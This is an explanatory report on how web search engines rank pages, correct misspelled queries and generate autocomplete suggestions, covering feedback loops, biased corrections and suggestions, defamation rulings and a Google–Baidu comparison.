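# Learned ranking, query correction and personalisation in web search: how they adapt to users, what they influence, and whether they need safety analysis

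## How a web search engine turns a query into results

A web search engine is a program that takes a query, the words a person types or speaks, and returns a results page. This page lists links to web pages, now usually mixed with maps, information boxes, advertisements and sometimes an answer written by a language model. People submit billions of queries a day (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025, *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*). In the United States, most of them go to Google. *Market or Markets* (Hu, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) tracked the browsers of 926 US residents from August to December 2020 and found that Google received 71.8% of their searches on general search engines and Microsoft's Bing 23.8%. The tracking software ran only in Chrome and Firefox, so the figures probably describe desktop use better than phone use. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District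 of Columbia set the remedies in an antitrust case that Google had lost. Its *Memorandum Opinion* found that Google was still dominant and that no existing rival had taken market share from it. The court also noted that tens of millions of people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT questions they would previously have searched for.

A search engine changes with use. It rewrites queries, orders pages partly by what earlier searchers clicked, and adjusts some results to the searcher's location or history. This report covers how these parts adapt to users, how they affect what users read, believe and choose, and whether they need safety analysis, meaning a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, with their causes, controls and measurements.

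Search companies keep most details of how their engines work secret. Much of what outsiders know about Google's comes from the antitrust case, where engineers testified and internal slides became exhibits. This evidence is detailed but partisan. One issue in the case was how much of Google's search quality came from the volume of its user data, so Google's witnesses had a reason to present that data as less important than the engineering. On that point, slides that Google's engineers wrote for one another deserve more weight than the testimony.

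### One query, stage by stage

Before anyone searches, a crawler fetches pages from the web, and Google builds an index from them. Like the index of a book, it lists the pages where each word occurs. The index held perhaps 400 billion documents in 2020, according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* (Goodwin, 2023), a trade journalist's digest of testimony by the vice-president who led Google's search quality team. The web has trillions of pages, many of them spam, so Google leaves most of them out of the index, and those pages cannot appear in the results.

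Before ranking results, a search engine interprets the query, which can involve correcting, completing, expanding or rewriting it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit containing notes of the call, gives an example. While speaking with James Allan, an expert in the case, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugging window. It showed that the software had expanded "umass" to "University of Massachusetts", marked "James" as a first name, and listed "Allen" as a possible spelling of "Allan". Every later stage uses this interpretation, so a mistake in it can affect the final results.

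To retrieve pages, the software next goes through the index lists for the words in the query and keeps the pages that appear on all of them. Google sorts the lists so that pages likely to be good are near the front, which allows the software to stop after some tens of thousands of pages. In a second method, a trained model converts the query and each page into vectors (long lists of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the software fetches the pages whose vectors are closest to the query's. This can find a relevant page that uses different words from the query. According to Nayak, this method is extremely fast and works well for common queries but can do poorly on rare ones.

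Tens of thousands of pages are still too many to examine closely, so a light scoring step cuts them to several hundred. Scoring depends on signals, which are measured properties of a page, or of a page and a query together. The oldest signals are based on words. A page scores higher if it contains the query's words often, and rare words count for more than common ones, so in Allan's case "umass" would normally carry more weight than "james". In a second call, recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim, another Google engineer, described the basic mix as the links pointing to a page, the words on it, and clicks, which historically meant how long people stayed on the page before going back to the results. A separate quality score estimates how trustworthy the page is, and depends mostly on the site and only a little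 on the query. Freshness and distance from the searcher matter for some queries and hardly at all for others.

Google groups these raw signals into a smaller number of top-level signals. Each is a weighted sum of logarithms:

S = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …

Here each x is a raw signal and each w is its weight. Because of the logarithm, a rise in a signal from 10 to 100 adds as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000, which makes it harder for one very large number to dominate the total. The debugging window listed the value of every top-level signal, and the total, for each of the ten links on Allan's results page. An engineer could compare any two links and see which signals had put one above the other.

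The remaining candidates then go through ranking that takes more computation. Google's first deep-learning ranker adjusted the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages, because running it on hundreds took too much computation. Other small programs reorder lists that are already complete. None of these steps can restore a page that an earlier, cruder stage has dropped.

Assembling the results page is a separate ranking problem. Maps, fact panels and sports scores each have their own ranking, and Google's software must then decide whether each box appears and whether it goes above or below the links. To compare a weather box with a web page, it needs a common measure, which Goodwin reports Google builds from clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes. The box that shows suicide help lines has to appear for a person in crisis, but not for everyone whose query contains the word "suicide". Kim said that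 a great deal of work had gone into its thresholds.

Finally, Google logs the searcher's clicks, time spent on a page and quick returns to the results. Engineers use this click data as evidence of what people wanted. In 2021, one Google system summarised the last 24 hours of such behaviour with a delay of only about ten minutes.

### Rules, models and tables

A web search engine is made of different kinds of parts, so "the algorithm" does not refer to any single thing. Knowing this is more useful than knowing the number of signals, which is uncertain. Nayak has put it at over a hundred on some occasions and at several hundred on another, and the total depends heavily on whether variants are counted separately.

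Google's engineers fit most ranking signals to data rather than writing them from first principles, although Kim called almost all of them "hand-crafted". An engineer chooses a curve, often S-shaped, to convert a raw measurement into a score, and uses data to work out where the curve should rise. For most signals this involves a regression on page content, user clicks and human raters' judgements, so searchers' behaviour has shaped many of the hand-crafted signals too. When a result goes wrong, an engineer can find the curve responsible and change it. Kim considered this a big advantage over Microsoft's search engine, which he said relied on complex machine learning that was hard to fix, but he was speaking as a competitor and offered no measurement to support the claim.

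Learned models lack some of this legibility. In learned ranking, a model fitted to data such as clicks and ratings orders the results, and no engineer sets its internal numbers one by one. The model can score a page for a query nobody has typed before, because the query resembles others in the training data. However, nobody can say exactly what the model has learned, as Nayak acknowledged in court about one of Google's models. Google began using deep learning in ranking in 2015, and it weighs the models' outputs alongside its other signals. Nayak considered it risky to hand the whole ranking over to such models, since they would be very hard to control.

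Search engines also use stored click tables. The main one is Navboost, which Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described as "just a giant table" in a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*. It records how many clicks each document received for a given query over the latest 13 months, with separate sections for different places and devices. The table cannot generalise, and it holds no information about pages that no one has clicked. It still adapts to users, because new months of behaviour replace old ones. Much of the way search engines adapt to users therefore happens without machine learning.

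Between 2023 and early 2025, Google's engineers described this division of labour. By the end of that period, Nayak said, Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models.

### How Google tests a change

Engineers constantly propose changes to the ranking, and most of these changes need a quicker test than releasing them to users. Researchers have long used a fixed set of queries for which people have judged the relevance of each document. A formula then turns the judgements into a score for any ordering. One popular measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, usually divides each result's relevance grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the quotients, and divides the sum by the highest sum that any ordering could reach. A page with grade 3 adds 3 to the sum in first place but only 1.5 in third. Coghlan and colleagues point out that each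 such measure contains a model of a user, in this case someone who finds it increasingly effortful to go down the list.

Google does this with about 16,000 raters around the world, who judge results by a public guideline of some 160 pages. They assess how well a page fits the query and how reliable it is, and Google combines their judgements into a score from 0 to 100. Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. A test set might contain 15,000 queries. Google keeps the old ratings, so when an engineer tries a new formula, most of the pages it brings up are already rated and only the rest have to go to raters. In a slower variant, raters see the old and new results side by side.

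Raters have to guess what a searcher wanted, and they may spend only a few minutes on a subject the searcher has known for years. Internal Google documents from 2018 and 2021, which Goodwin summarises, list some of the consequences: raters may not understand technical queries, cannot judge popularity accurately, and tend to undervalue fresh pages when the query calls for them.

In live tests with real searchers, Google can show the new version to some people and the old one to others, or interleave the two rankings in a single list and see which one's links attract more clicks. A 2016 slide lists the measure as long clicks weighted by position. A long click is one after which the person does not return straight to the results. This measure reflects the preferences of people who know what they were looking for, but it also favours results with headlines that people cannot resist.

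Raters' scores and live tests can disagree. Nayak testified that when Google slightly improves the quality of the pages it shows, the live tests often come out slightly worse, because people miss the clickbait that has moved down. For this reason, Google treats the raters' score as its main measure. It has also checked that score against behaviour and found that use of search rose roughly linearly with the score over the range tested. More use is only indirect evidence of more help, though, and a person who gets a good answer at once may have less reason to search again. None of these tests directly measures whether people came away from the results page better informed.

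### Proxy objectives and feedback loops

Rater scores, long clicks and the amount of use are all proxy objectives, measurable quantities that engineers optimise in place of what they want. A search for "currency conversion" shows how a proxy can go wrong. Nayak recalled an early signal that used a link's click rate (how often people clicked it compared with how often it appeared) as a proxy for the quality of the page. But people click the first link partly because of its position.

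Suppose two converters are equally good, but the top one gets 30 clicks per hundred appearances and the second gets 15, purely because of their positions. A ranking based on click rate would keep the first on top, where it would continue to get twice as many clicks, and next month's data would seem to confirm the ranking. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output changes the behaviour it next learns from. According to the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, a Google engineer developed a version of the signal that took position into account. One way to do this is to compare a link's clicks with the average for links in the same position. This correction can't help a third converter that never reaches the results page, because it has no clicks to correct.

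In slides that Goodwin reproduces, Google's engineers wrote that showing people what they want to click was close to the ultimate goal but not the goal itself, and that pursuing it would promote clickbait and pornography and push official pages down. Their strategy was to predict clicks, boost the results that people were likely to click, and then patch up problems with quality and relevance, which they said Google had done for years. Nayak, by contrast, said in 2025 that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better user experience. The two accounts are compatible if Nayak meant that Google doesn't rely on click prediction alone, but the slides suggest that clicks were more central to the system than one would gather from his remark.

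Feedback loops can also improve a search engine. One idea is that high quality attracts more users, whose behaviour gives engineers more to analyse, which raises quality again. Hal Varian accepted this as more or less right in an email that became a trial exhibit, though he gave much of the credit to the people doing the analysis. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's contracts to be the default search engine had prevented rivals from gathering the queries and related data they needed to compete.

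## How spelling correction changes a query, and whom its errors affect

About one query in ten contains a misspelling, according to Google. Microsoft's *Speller100*, an engineering post about Bing's spelling software, reports that about 15% of Bing queries do. Some people guess at a word they can't spell ("garbledygook" for "gobbledygook"), and others know the word but hit the wrong key. Google sees over 10,000 variants of queries like "YouTube" from typing errors alone. A misspelled word matches the wrong pages, so Bing corrects the spelling before it does anything else with the query.

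A list of known misspellings would not be enough, because many misspellings turn up only once. New queries that are spelled correctly also keep arriving. Prabhakar Raghavan, then Google's head of search, said that 15% of each day's queries were new to Google (The Verge Today, *Google search ai machine learning spelling video chapters better results*, 2020). The software has to estimate whether an unfamiliar word is an error or a rare word.

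### The noisy-channel method

The traditional method treats typing as a noisy channel. The person has a query in mind, typing sometimes garbles it, and the software works backwards from the garbled version. If c is a query the person might have intended, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | typed) = P(c) × P(typed | c) / P(typed)

P(typed) is the same for every candidate c, so the software only needs to find the c with the largest P(c) × P(typed | c). The first term, the prior, measures how common c is, and search engines have long estimated it from the text of web pages. The second, the slip term, is the probability that someone who intended c would type this string. The typed string is also a candidate, and its slip term is the probability of typing it correctly.

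Suppose someone types "gpick", the name of a real but little-known program for picking colours off a screen. The software compares it with the common word "pick". The numbers here are invented:

| Intended query | P(c) | P(typed \| c) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpick | 10⁻⁸ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 |
| pick | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 |

"Pick" scores about ten times higher, so the query is corrected to "pick". In a billion queries, 100,000 people would want "pick" and 100 of them would type "gpick" by accident, while only ten people would want the program. The correction is right for 91% of the people who type "gpick", but wrong for everyone who wanted the program and spelled its name correctly.

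The result depends heavily on the slip term. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014) uses a simple model for errors that turn one word into another. The model gives every word the same chance of being typed correctly and divides the remaining probability equally among its variants. With a 0.95 chance of success and fifty variants, each variant gets 0.05/50 = 0.001, the figure in the table. A better model would take keyboard layout into account. The letter g is far from p, so an accidental "gpick" may be ten times rarer, with a slip term of 0.0001. That would lower the probability of "pick" from 0.91 to 0.51.

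Other words in the query can reverse the result, because the prior is the probability of the whole query. If "gpick linux" has a prior of 10⁻⁹ and "pick linux" has one of 10⁻⁸, the products are 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. The probability that the user meant "gpick linux" is then about 99%, so the software should leave the query alone. People who type a rare word on its own are therefore the most likely to have it wrongly corrected.

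### Asking or replacing

A search engine can suggest a correction or make it automatically. When Google's software is "pretty sure" of an error, the results page shows the alternative after "did you mean". When it is "very confident", Google shows results for the corrected query straight away, with a notice and a link back to the original spelling. Google doesn't publish the thresholds. If it suggested corrections above 0.6 confidence and made them above 0.95, someone who typed "gpick" would see a suggestion at 0.91 but still get results for the program. If the upper threshold were 0.9, they would get results for "pick".

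The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Say that replacing a good query does k times as much harm as leaving a misspelled one alone, and that the query has a probability p of being misspelled. Replacing it has an expected harm of k(1 − p), and leaving it alone has an expected harm of p, so replacement is better when

p > k / (1 + k)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong replacement is twenty times worse, the threshold is about 0.95. For "gpick", replacement is better unless k is above 10.5. Asking the user is a useful compromise in the middle range, since someone who made a typing error has to click once and someone who didn't only has to glance at the suggestion.

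Engineers who build such systems tend to think that k is greater than 1. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) calls over-correction more harmful to users than under-correction. Its model is cautious by design and attempted to correct 72% of misspelled queries, compared with 99% for a large language model. *GUIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a corrector for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, takes the same view of false corrections in query recommendation. These are engineering judgements rather than measurements of k, but they seem reasonable, because people can usually spot their own typing errors and can't easily see why a correct query brought up the wrong pages.

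Engineers can also separate writing a correction from deciding whether to show it. Google does this in its grammar checker, which appears mainly when a query includes the words "grammar check". *Grammar checking at Google Search scale* (Malmi and Adamek, 2023) describes one model that proposes a correction and a second that judges whether the result is grammatical. This makes it easier to trade precision, the share of corrections that are right, against recall, the share of errors that get fixed.

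The Japanese music system also has a list of high-traffic queries with verified corrections, which overrides the model. This list prevents the mistakes that would affect the most people, but it would never include a word like "gpick". It therefore mostly protects queries that are already protected by their high priors.

### Neural spelling models

Google's older software handled new misspellings by swapping letters for their neighbours on the keyboard until it reached a popular word. In October 2020, the company announced a neural network with 680 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Google says it runs in under two milliseconds and uses the relationships between all the words and letters in a query. For example, it can correct "average home coast" to the more likely "average home cost".

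"Coast" is a correctly spelled word, so a dictionary check would not have flagged it. Correcting such errors is riskier than correcting strings that are not words. Wilcox-O'Hearn tested this kind of correction on Wikipedia text in which each word had a 1 in 200 chance of being swapped for a similarly spelled one. Her model predicted each word from the two before it. It was nearly always right when it only had to choose between an original sentence and an altered copy. When it could change any word, it couldn't reliably find the true errors without introducing many more, because many of the words people had written were less probable than a similarly spelled alternative. Modern networks use much more context, which should help, but Google's account of its model gives no error rates.

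Microsoft introduced Speller100 at around the same time to extend correction in Bing from about two dozen languages to more than a hundred. For most of the new languages, it had few or no examples of misspelled queries with their corrections. Its engineers therefore created artificial errors by randomly swapping, inserting, deleting and replacing letters in ordinary text from web pages, and trained a network to restore the original. In languages with no real training data, this training alone let the model's top candidates fix 50% of errors. Microsoft considered this too low for use because, with 15% of queries misspelled, 7.5% of all queries would be left without a proper correction.

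Microsoft next built about a dozen models, one for each group of related languages. "Blood" is "bloed" in Dutch and Afrikaans, "Blut" in German and "Blutt" in Luxembourgish, so what a model learns from misspellings in English and German can help it correct Luxembourgish. In live tests, the number of pages with no results fell by up to 30%, and people rewrote their queries by hand 5% less often. Clicks on the spelling suggestion rose "from single digits to 67%", and clicks on anything on the page rose from single digits to 70%. These click figures probably describe a subset of queries that had been failing badly, because very few search engines could survive with fewer than one click per ten results pages. Microsoft doesn't identify the subset or the languages, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

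Neither company seems to have published a successor to these models, so outsiders can't tell what software corrects queries on Google or Bing in 2026. Malmi and Adamek wrote in October 2023 that "did you mean" already handled simple typos. In May 2026, Google announced a new search box that runs on its language model Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Marketing Edge's *Google unveils intelligent search box in biggest redesign since 1998* (2026). A Google representative quoted in TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* (2026) said the box came with an updated suggestion system to help people write long questions. Longer questions should be easier to correct, for the same reason that adding "linux" helped with "gpick", but Google has not said whether the spelling software itself changed.

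Other kinds of search engine give some idea of how well large language models correct queries. *PRECISE* (2026) describes a shopping search engine whose developers used Claude 3 Sonnet to fix typos and translate queries from Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They deployed it after search quality improved in a live test, though apparently only for common and moderately common queries. In the Japanese music system, a large language model got 27.2% of characters wrong, compared with 11.6% for a small six-layer model. *QE-RAG* (2025) also found that language models tend to change parts of a query that were already correct. When also given retrieved documents, a model may answer the query instead of correcting it.

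At Kuaishou, Yang and colleagues replaced a fine-tuned language model with GUIDE, which can only exchange Chinese characters for others that sound or look alike. During training, the software replaces each character with a code shared by similar characters, and the network learns to recover the original. This prevents a short, ambiguous query from turning into an unrelated popular phrase. GUIDE still favours popular queries, but its training weights each query by the logarithm of its search count, so one with a million searches counts only about six times as much as an equally recent one with ten.

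On Kuaishou's own data, GUIDE scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.27 for the best language-model method. This comparison favours GUIDE, since none of the other systems had trained on Kuaishou's logs. On a public set of Chinese queries, GUIDE scored 0.49 against 0.48, and more than half of its corrections were wrong. In a live test, the share of misspelled suggestions fell by four-fifths according to one set of figures in the paper and by two-thirds according to the other. The results suggest that a larger model does not solve the "gpick" problem. Without constraints, language models also tend towards common phrases.

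### Learning from the link back

A click on the link back to the original spelling also provides training data, because it shows that the correction was wrong for that query. Microsoft says search engines have largely used this feedback to build precise models of spelling mistakes, and that it works especially well in languages where many people provide it. Google says it learns from people's responses to suggestions, whether or not they accept them.

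A missing click is harder to interpret. The person may have been happy with the correction, not noticed it, or given up. Suppose 1,000 people type "gpick" and Google replaces it automatically, though about 87 of them wanted the program. If a quarter of those 87 click the link back, the log records 22 such clicks. Software that counted every other search as a success would estimate that the correction was right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 91%. Engineers could then raise the threshold for automatic replacement from 0.9 to 0.95 and "gpick" would still be replaced. This is the same feedback loop as with the currency converters, except that here the correction itself keeps most of its errors out of the log.

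Engineers could reduce this problem by leaving a small random share of doubtful queries uncorrected and seeing which pages people choose, or by looking for people who retype the original word a few seconds later. Neither Google nor Microsoft says whether it does this, or how many people overlook the notice. "Did you mean" produces better evidence than automatic replacement, because the person sees results for the original query and can choose between them and the alternative. Google also worked to add correction to the completions it offers as people type on phones, according to Ben Gomes of Google, whose testimony appears in a transcript from The Capitol Forum (2023). A person who accepts a corrected completion never submits the misspelling, so there is no link back to the original spelling.

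Under-correction can also reinforce itself. Yang and colleagues point out that platforms often build their suggestions from old queries. A misspelling that appears among them attracts clicks, and the software then collects it again as a popular query. With enough clicks, a misspelling can acquire a prior probability as high as a real word's.

Search engines with more users collect more of this feedback. Google's Glue, a log of queries and what people did with the results, includes spelling corrections alongside clicks, hovers and time spent on the page, according to PPC Land's *Google ordered to share Glue data system in landmark antitrust ruling*. How much the feedback improves correction is uncertain. Google ran an experiment for the antitrust trial to estimate the value of its user data, but the US Department of Justice (2023) objected in its slides that Google retrained only six components,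 which it chose for their expected effect on the ranking of web links. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about spelling correction. The Department was arguing that user data mattered a great deal, so it had an interest in finding gaps, but this gap is evident from the experiment's design.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share the user data behind Glue with qualified rivals, with privacy safeguards. Google must also offer them five-year licences to its search results, together with the query correction and rewriting that it already supplies to other companies. In the first year, a rival can use these licensed services for up to 40% of its US queries, and the cap then declines. A small search engine could get much better spelling correction this way, but it would also get Google's mistakes, so people who switched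 engines because of a bad correction might see the same one again.

### "He invented" and "taught himself"

In 2007, people noticed that a Google search for "she invented" produced "Did you mean 'he invented'?". *Is Google Sexist?* (Bryant, 2007) relays a newspaper reader's report that the same thing happened with "she owns" and "she responsible", but not with "she cooks" or "she cleans", and that "he invents" did not bring up "she invents". A Google spokesperson denied any bias and said the algorithm had generated the suggestion as a "best-guess" alternative, without human input.

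Michael Zimmer, a researcher who had often criticised search engines for bias in their design, thought the cause was probably a table of word frequencies. If "he invented" is much more common in ordinary text than "she invented", software that looks for a similar but more common phrase will suggest it. This explains why the suggestions went in only one direction, and why the software left "she cooks" alone if that phrase was common enough. If so, Google's software reflected a bias in what people write. Zimmer added that Google could still decide not to show such suggestions.

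In a similar case in 2014, an editor at the conference organisation TED searched for "english major who taught herself calculus", and Google asked whether she meant "himself". About 3,500 people retweeted her screenshot, many of them after trying the search themselves. In a reply that TED (2014) printed in full, Google said that "taught himself calculus" appeared about 282,000 times on the web and "taught herself calculus" about 4,000 times. It said the software may suggest one of two such phrases when it is much more common than the other.

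Those counts, with a ratio of about 70 to 1, are not enough to explain the suggestion if the software was correcting typing errors. Under the noisy-channel rule, the software would suggest "himself" only if more than about 1.3% of people who meant to type "himself" had typed "herself". That seems far too many, because the words differ in two letters and people rarely confuse them. The software must have treated the words as much closer than a realistic slip term would allow. The 2007 case is easier to explain as a supposed slip, because "she" and "he" differ by only one letter.

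Google said the full process was more complex than comparing counts, and one of its engineers wrote that the spelling algorithm sometimes "learns" bad corrections. Engineers can fix a bad slip term even if the web gains no more sentences about women who taught themselves calculus. Zimmer's explanation is therefore probably right about where the imbalance began, but the 2014 case suggests the software's design also contributed.

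In both cases, Google asked whether the user meant something else but did not replace the query. The TED editor's first result was still the book she wanted, *The Calculus Diaries*, so she didn't lose any information. The suggestion was offensive because it implied that a woman in that sentence was probably a mistake. An automatic replacement could also have pushed the book down the page or off it.

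### Names, dialects and small languages

Names are a weak point for spelling correction because many are rare, and many differ by only one letter from a more common name or word, as "Allan" does from "Allen".

The most detailed test of how software corrects names covered autocorrect on phones, tablets and computers, not web search. For *Autocorrecting for Whiteness* (2021), Dyal-Chand and her research assistants typed 92 names into several devices and programs. She took the names from lists of popular baby names in New York City, Georgia and Texas, choosing ones that were popular in groups other than non-Hispanic white people and did not appear on the lists of most popular white names. An iPhone changed "Ayaan" to "Susan" and "Amari" to "amazing". An older iPad changed "Aarav" to "aardvark", and WhatsApp on an Android phone changed "Jayla" to "Kayla". Microsoft Word only underlined names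 in red.

Dyal-Chand describes the test as qualitative and says it shows that the bias exists but doesn't establish its statistical significance. She also tested some common white names, but only enough to justify a more systematic comparison. She was puzzled that the same phone would replace one name and merely underline another that seemed just as unusual. This may be partly because some names are spelled like more popular ones. "Jayla" is one letter from the popular "Kayla", and a name with no close match would be less likely to be replaced. But that would not explain why "Ayaan" became "Susan".

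Web search could handle such names better than autocorrect, because a search engine's vocabulary comes from the web, which contains far more names than a phone's dictionary, and a surname or city in the query provides useful context. But it could also handle them worse. One of Dyal-Chand's proposed remedies, leaving capitalised words alone, would achieve little in search because people often type names in lower case. Many phones also add a name to their dictionary after the user has typed it a few times. In search, that helps neither a stranger looking for a person with that name for the first time nor the person being searched for, who may never learn that the search went wrong.

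No one appears to have published the error rates of spelling correction in web search by ethnicity of name or by dialect. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) asked Black users whether autocorrect and spell check excluded or hindered them, but such interviews can't produce a rate. *Behind the Mask* (2022) shows that measurement is feasible in a related field, by testing software that finds names in text in order to hide them. In one set of names, Google's cloud service missed 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 18.6% of white ones. In another, it missed Black and white names about equally often, at 18.1% and 18.5%, though that set contained only 20 Black names. Such gaps can evidently vary considerably depending on which names are tested, so a single test of a search engine would not be conclusive.

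For dialect, the closest evidence comes from Kuaishou. Some regional accents of Mandarin merge the sounds n and l, or h and f, and these confusions carry over into typing because people enter characters by their pronunciation. Yang and colleagues tried a version of GUIDE that treated such sounds as interchangeable. It scored lower overall than the version that kept them apart, which became the default. That default is sensible for the average query, but the overall score doesn't measure how it affected people with those accents, who may have been better off with the other version.

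For small languages, the closest figure to an error rate is Speller100's 50% recall before Microsoft added the language-family models. Microsoft reports double-digit improvements in precision and recall for the finished system, but gives no figures for individual languages. People who search in Luxembourgish may still get fewer good corrections than people who search in German, and they supply less of the feedback that would improve those corrections.

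A test of names in web search would need to account for how common each name is. The noisy-channel method should treat a rare English surname as badly as an equally rare Indian one if both are equally close in spelling to a common word. If the Indian name still fared worse, rarity could not be the whole explanation, and engineers would have to look for the cause in the slip model or its training data.

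## How search suggestions are produced and what they do to users

Spelling correction usually starts once a person has submitted a query. Search suggestions, also called autocomplete, appear while the person is still typing, so they can change what someone searches for as well as how they spell it. According to *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, a Google engineer built the feature in 2004 as an option, and Google turned it on for everyone in 2008. Epstein also cites a marketing analysis which found that people click a suggestion in about 23% of searches.

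### From a few letters to a list

When someone types "san f", Google offers completions such as "san francisco weather" and "san fernando mission". The software starts with past queries that match the typed letters, known as the prefix. The simplest way to rank them is by how often people who began with that prefix went on to each query:

P(query | prefix) = searches for the query / all searches beginning with the prefix

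If 1,000 recent searches began with "san f" and 300 of them were for "san francisco weather", that completion would score 0.3.

Google then adjusts the order of suggestions for language, place and freshness. People who type "driving test" in California and in Ontario see different place names, and those in Ontario see "centre" instead of "center". A basketball team normally attracts more searches than any one of its games, but after a big win the game may move up the list. Google also uses a person's own past searches, unless they turn off search personalisation.

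Long queries need another method, because few people have typed the same one before. Hardly anyone has searched for "the name of the thing at the front of a ship", but many queries contain "the front of a ship", so Google can predict just the ending. It also uses word patterns from across the web. Some suggestions may therefore be queries that nobody has submitted in full.

In the last step, Google's software is designed to block suggestions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and those unlikely to lead to reliable pages, such as rumours after a news event. Google's published policies also rule out suggestions that take a position on a politician or party, make claims about the integrity of an election, or link a named person with disparaging terms. Exceptions for educational, historical and current-affairs content leave a good deal to judgement. If a bad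 suggestion gets through and Google learns of it, staff remove it along with close variants. People can still type the whole query themselves.

Google relies partly on users to report what the filters miss. Jhaver (2026), in *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, interviewed 20 regular users of search engines, who all agreed that the reporting tools were hard to find. They wanted to hear what happened to their reports, and many wanted personal word filters. Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are. But if the tools are hard to find, bad suggestions about little-known people could easily survive, because few people see them and those who do may not find out how to report them.

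### How showing a suggestion makes it popular

Suppose 1,000 people a week type "best star trek". Half of them want "series" and half want "episodes", and there is room for only one suggestion. In the first week, "series" happens to get 505 searches and "episodes" 495, so the software starts suggesting "series". If one in ten of the people who wanted "episodes" accepts the suggestion anyway, the next week's log has 550 searches for "series" and 450 for "episodes", which looks like a clear preference even though users are still evenly split.

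The gap stays at 100 as long as people's interests stay the same, but it protects the leader. Let e be the share of people who want "episodes", and s the share of those people who accept "series" instead. "Episodes" takes the lead only when

e(1 − s) > (1 − e) + es, or e > 1 / (2(1 − s))

With s at 0.1, more than 55.6% of people would have to want "episodes" before the software suggested it.

A longer list would show both completions, but the order would still matter. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024), a paper about recommender systems, uses a common model in which the chance of noticing an item at position k is proportional to k^(−β). If β is 1, people are half as likely to notice the second item as the first. Google could correct for this by giving less weight to queries that people picked from the list than to ones they typed in full. Its public explanations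 don't mention this correction.

The gap can also grow if a suggestion attracts attention elsewhere. In 2012, Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google to remove suggestions related to "escort" and "prostitution" that appeared in searches for her name. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, report that the media coverage led people to search for the defamatory suggestions and click on them even more.

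People can exploit the same loop. Some companies pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to push unwelcome suggestions down the list by searching for chosen terms, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*.

### "Are jews evil"

In December 2016, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr typed "are jews" into Google. The suggestions included "are jews evil", a question she said she had never thought of asking. The first suggestion for "are women" was "are women evil", and the first about Muslims was "are muslims bad". She described this in *The Observer*, a British newspaper. A day later, the paper reported that Google had removed the suggestion about Jews and some of the others. Google did not comment on why it had left the rest.

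In *Autocompleted*, Raicu repeated some of the searches in May 2017. "Are jews" now produced four suggestions, none of them hostile. "Are christians" produced none at first and, on a later day, a question about eating pork. "Are women" led to the inoffensive "are women equal to men", but the first result for that query was an article called "7 Things to Know If You Think Women Are Equal to Men". The article was about inequalities in the United States, but a girl who saw only the title might have read it very differently. A filter that checks the words of a suggestion can't catch this kind of problem because it depends on the search results.

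### Rulings on defamatory suggestions

Google says that suggestions aren't assertions of fact or opinion, though it accepts that people may take them that way. Courts have had to decide what an ordinary user would understand them to mean.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on search suggestions in May 2013. The founder of a food supplement and cosmetics company had found that Google completed his name with the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". A lower court in Cologne had held that the suggestions showed only that other people had searched for those words together. The federal court held instead that users would expect a real connection between the man and the words, so a false suggestion could violate his personality rights. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but it became responsible once it knew of a violation.

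In *Trkulja v Google* (2018), the High Court of Australia considered a Melbourne man's claim that search results and suggestions linked him to the city's criminal underworld. A lower court had stopped the case because it saw no real prospect of success. The High Court reversed that decision, holding that at least some of the material was capable of conveying a defamatory meaning. The ruling did not make Google liable, because a trial still had to decide whether the material conveyed such a meaning.

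The German rule helps people who search for their own names and complain. Under its policy on names, which began in 2016, Google tries to block such suggestions before anyone complains. Neither ruling dealt with suggestions about whole groups, like those Cadwalladr found.

### Google and Baidu compared

Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of how search engines complete questions about groups of people, in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*. In November 2023, their software entered "Why are [group] so" for 146 groups, in English on Google and in Chinese on Baidu, the main search engine in China. The groups covered age, gender, lifestyle, nationality, ethnicity or region, politics, religion and sexual orientation.

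| | Google | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual-orientation groups with no suggestions | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Nationalities with suggestions | about half of 47 | all 47 |
| Suggestions that changed the question or the group | 389 of 734 (53%) | 685 of 1,659 (41%) |
| Negative share of the remaining suggestions | over half in every category except nationality | over half in every category |

The last row leaves out sexual orientation, because neither engine gave a suggestion that kept to the question.

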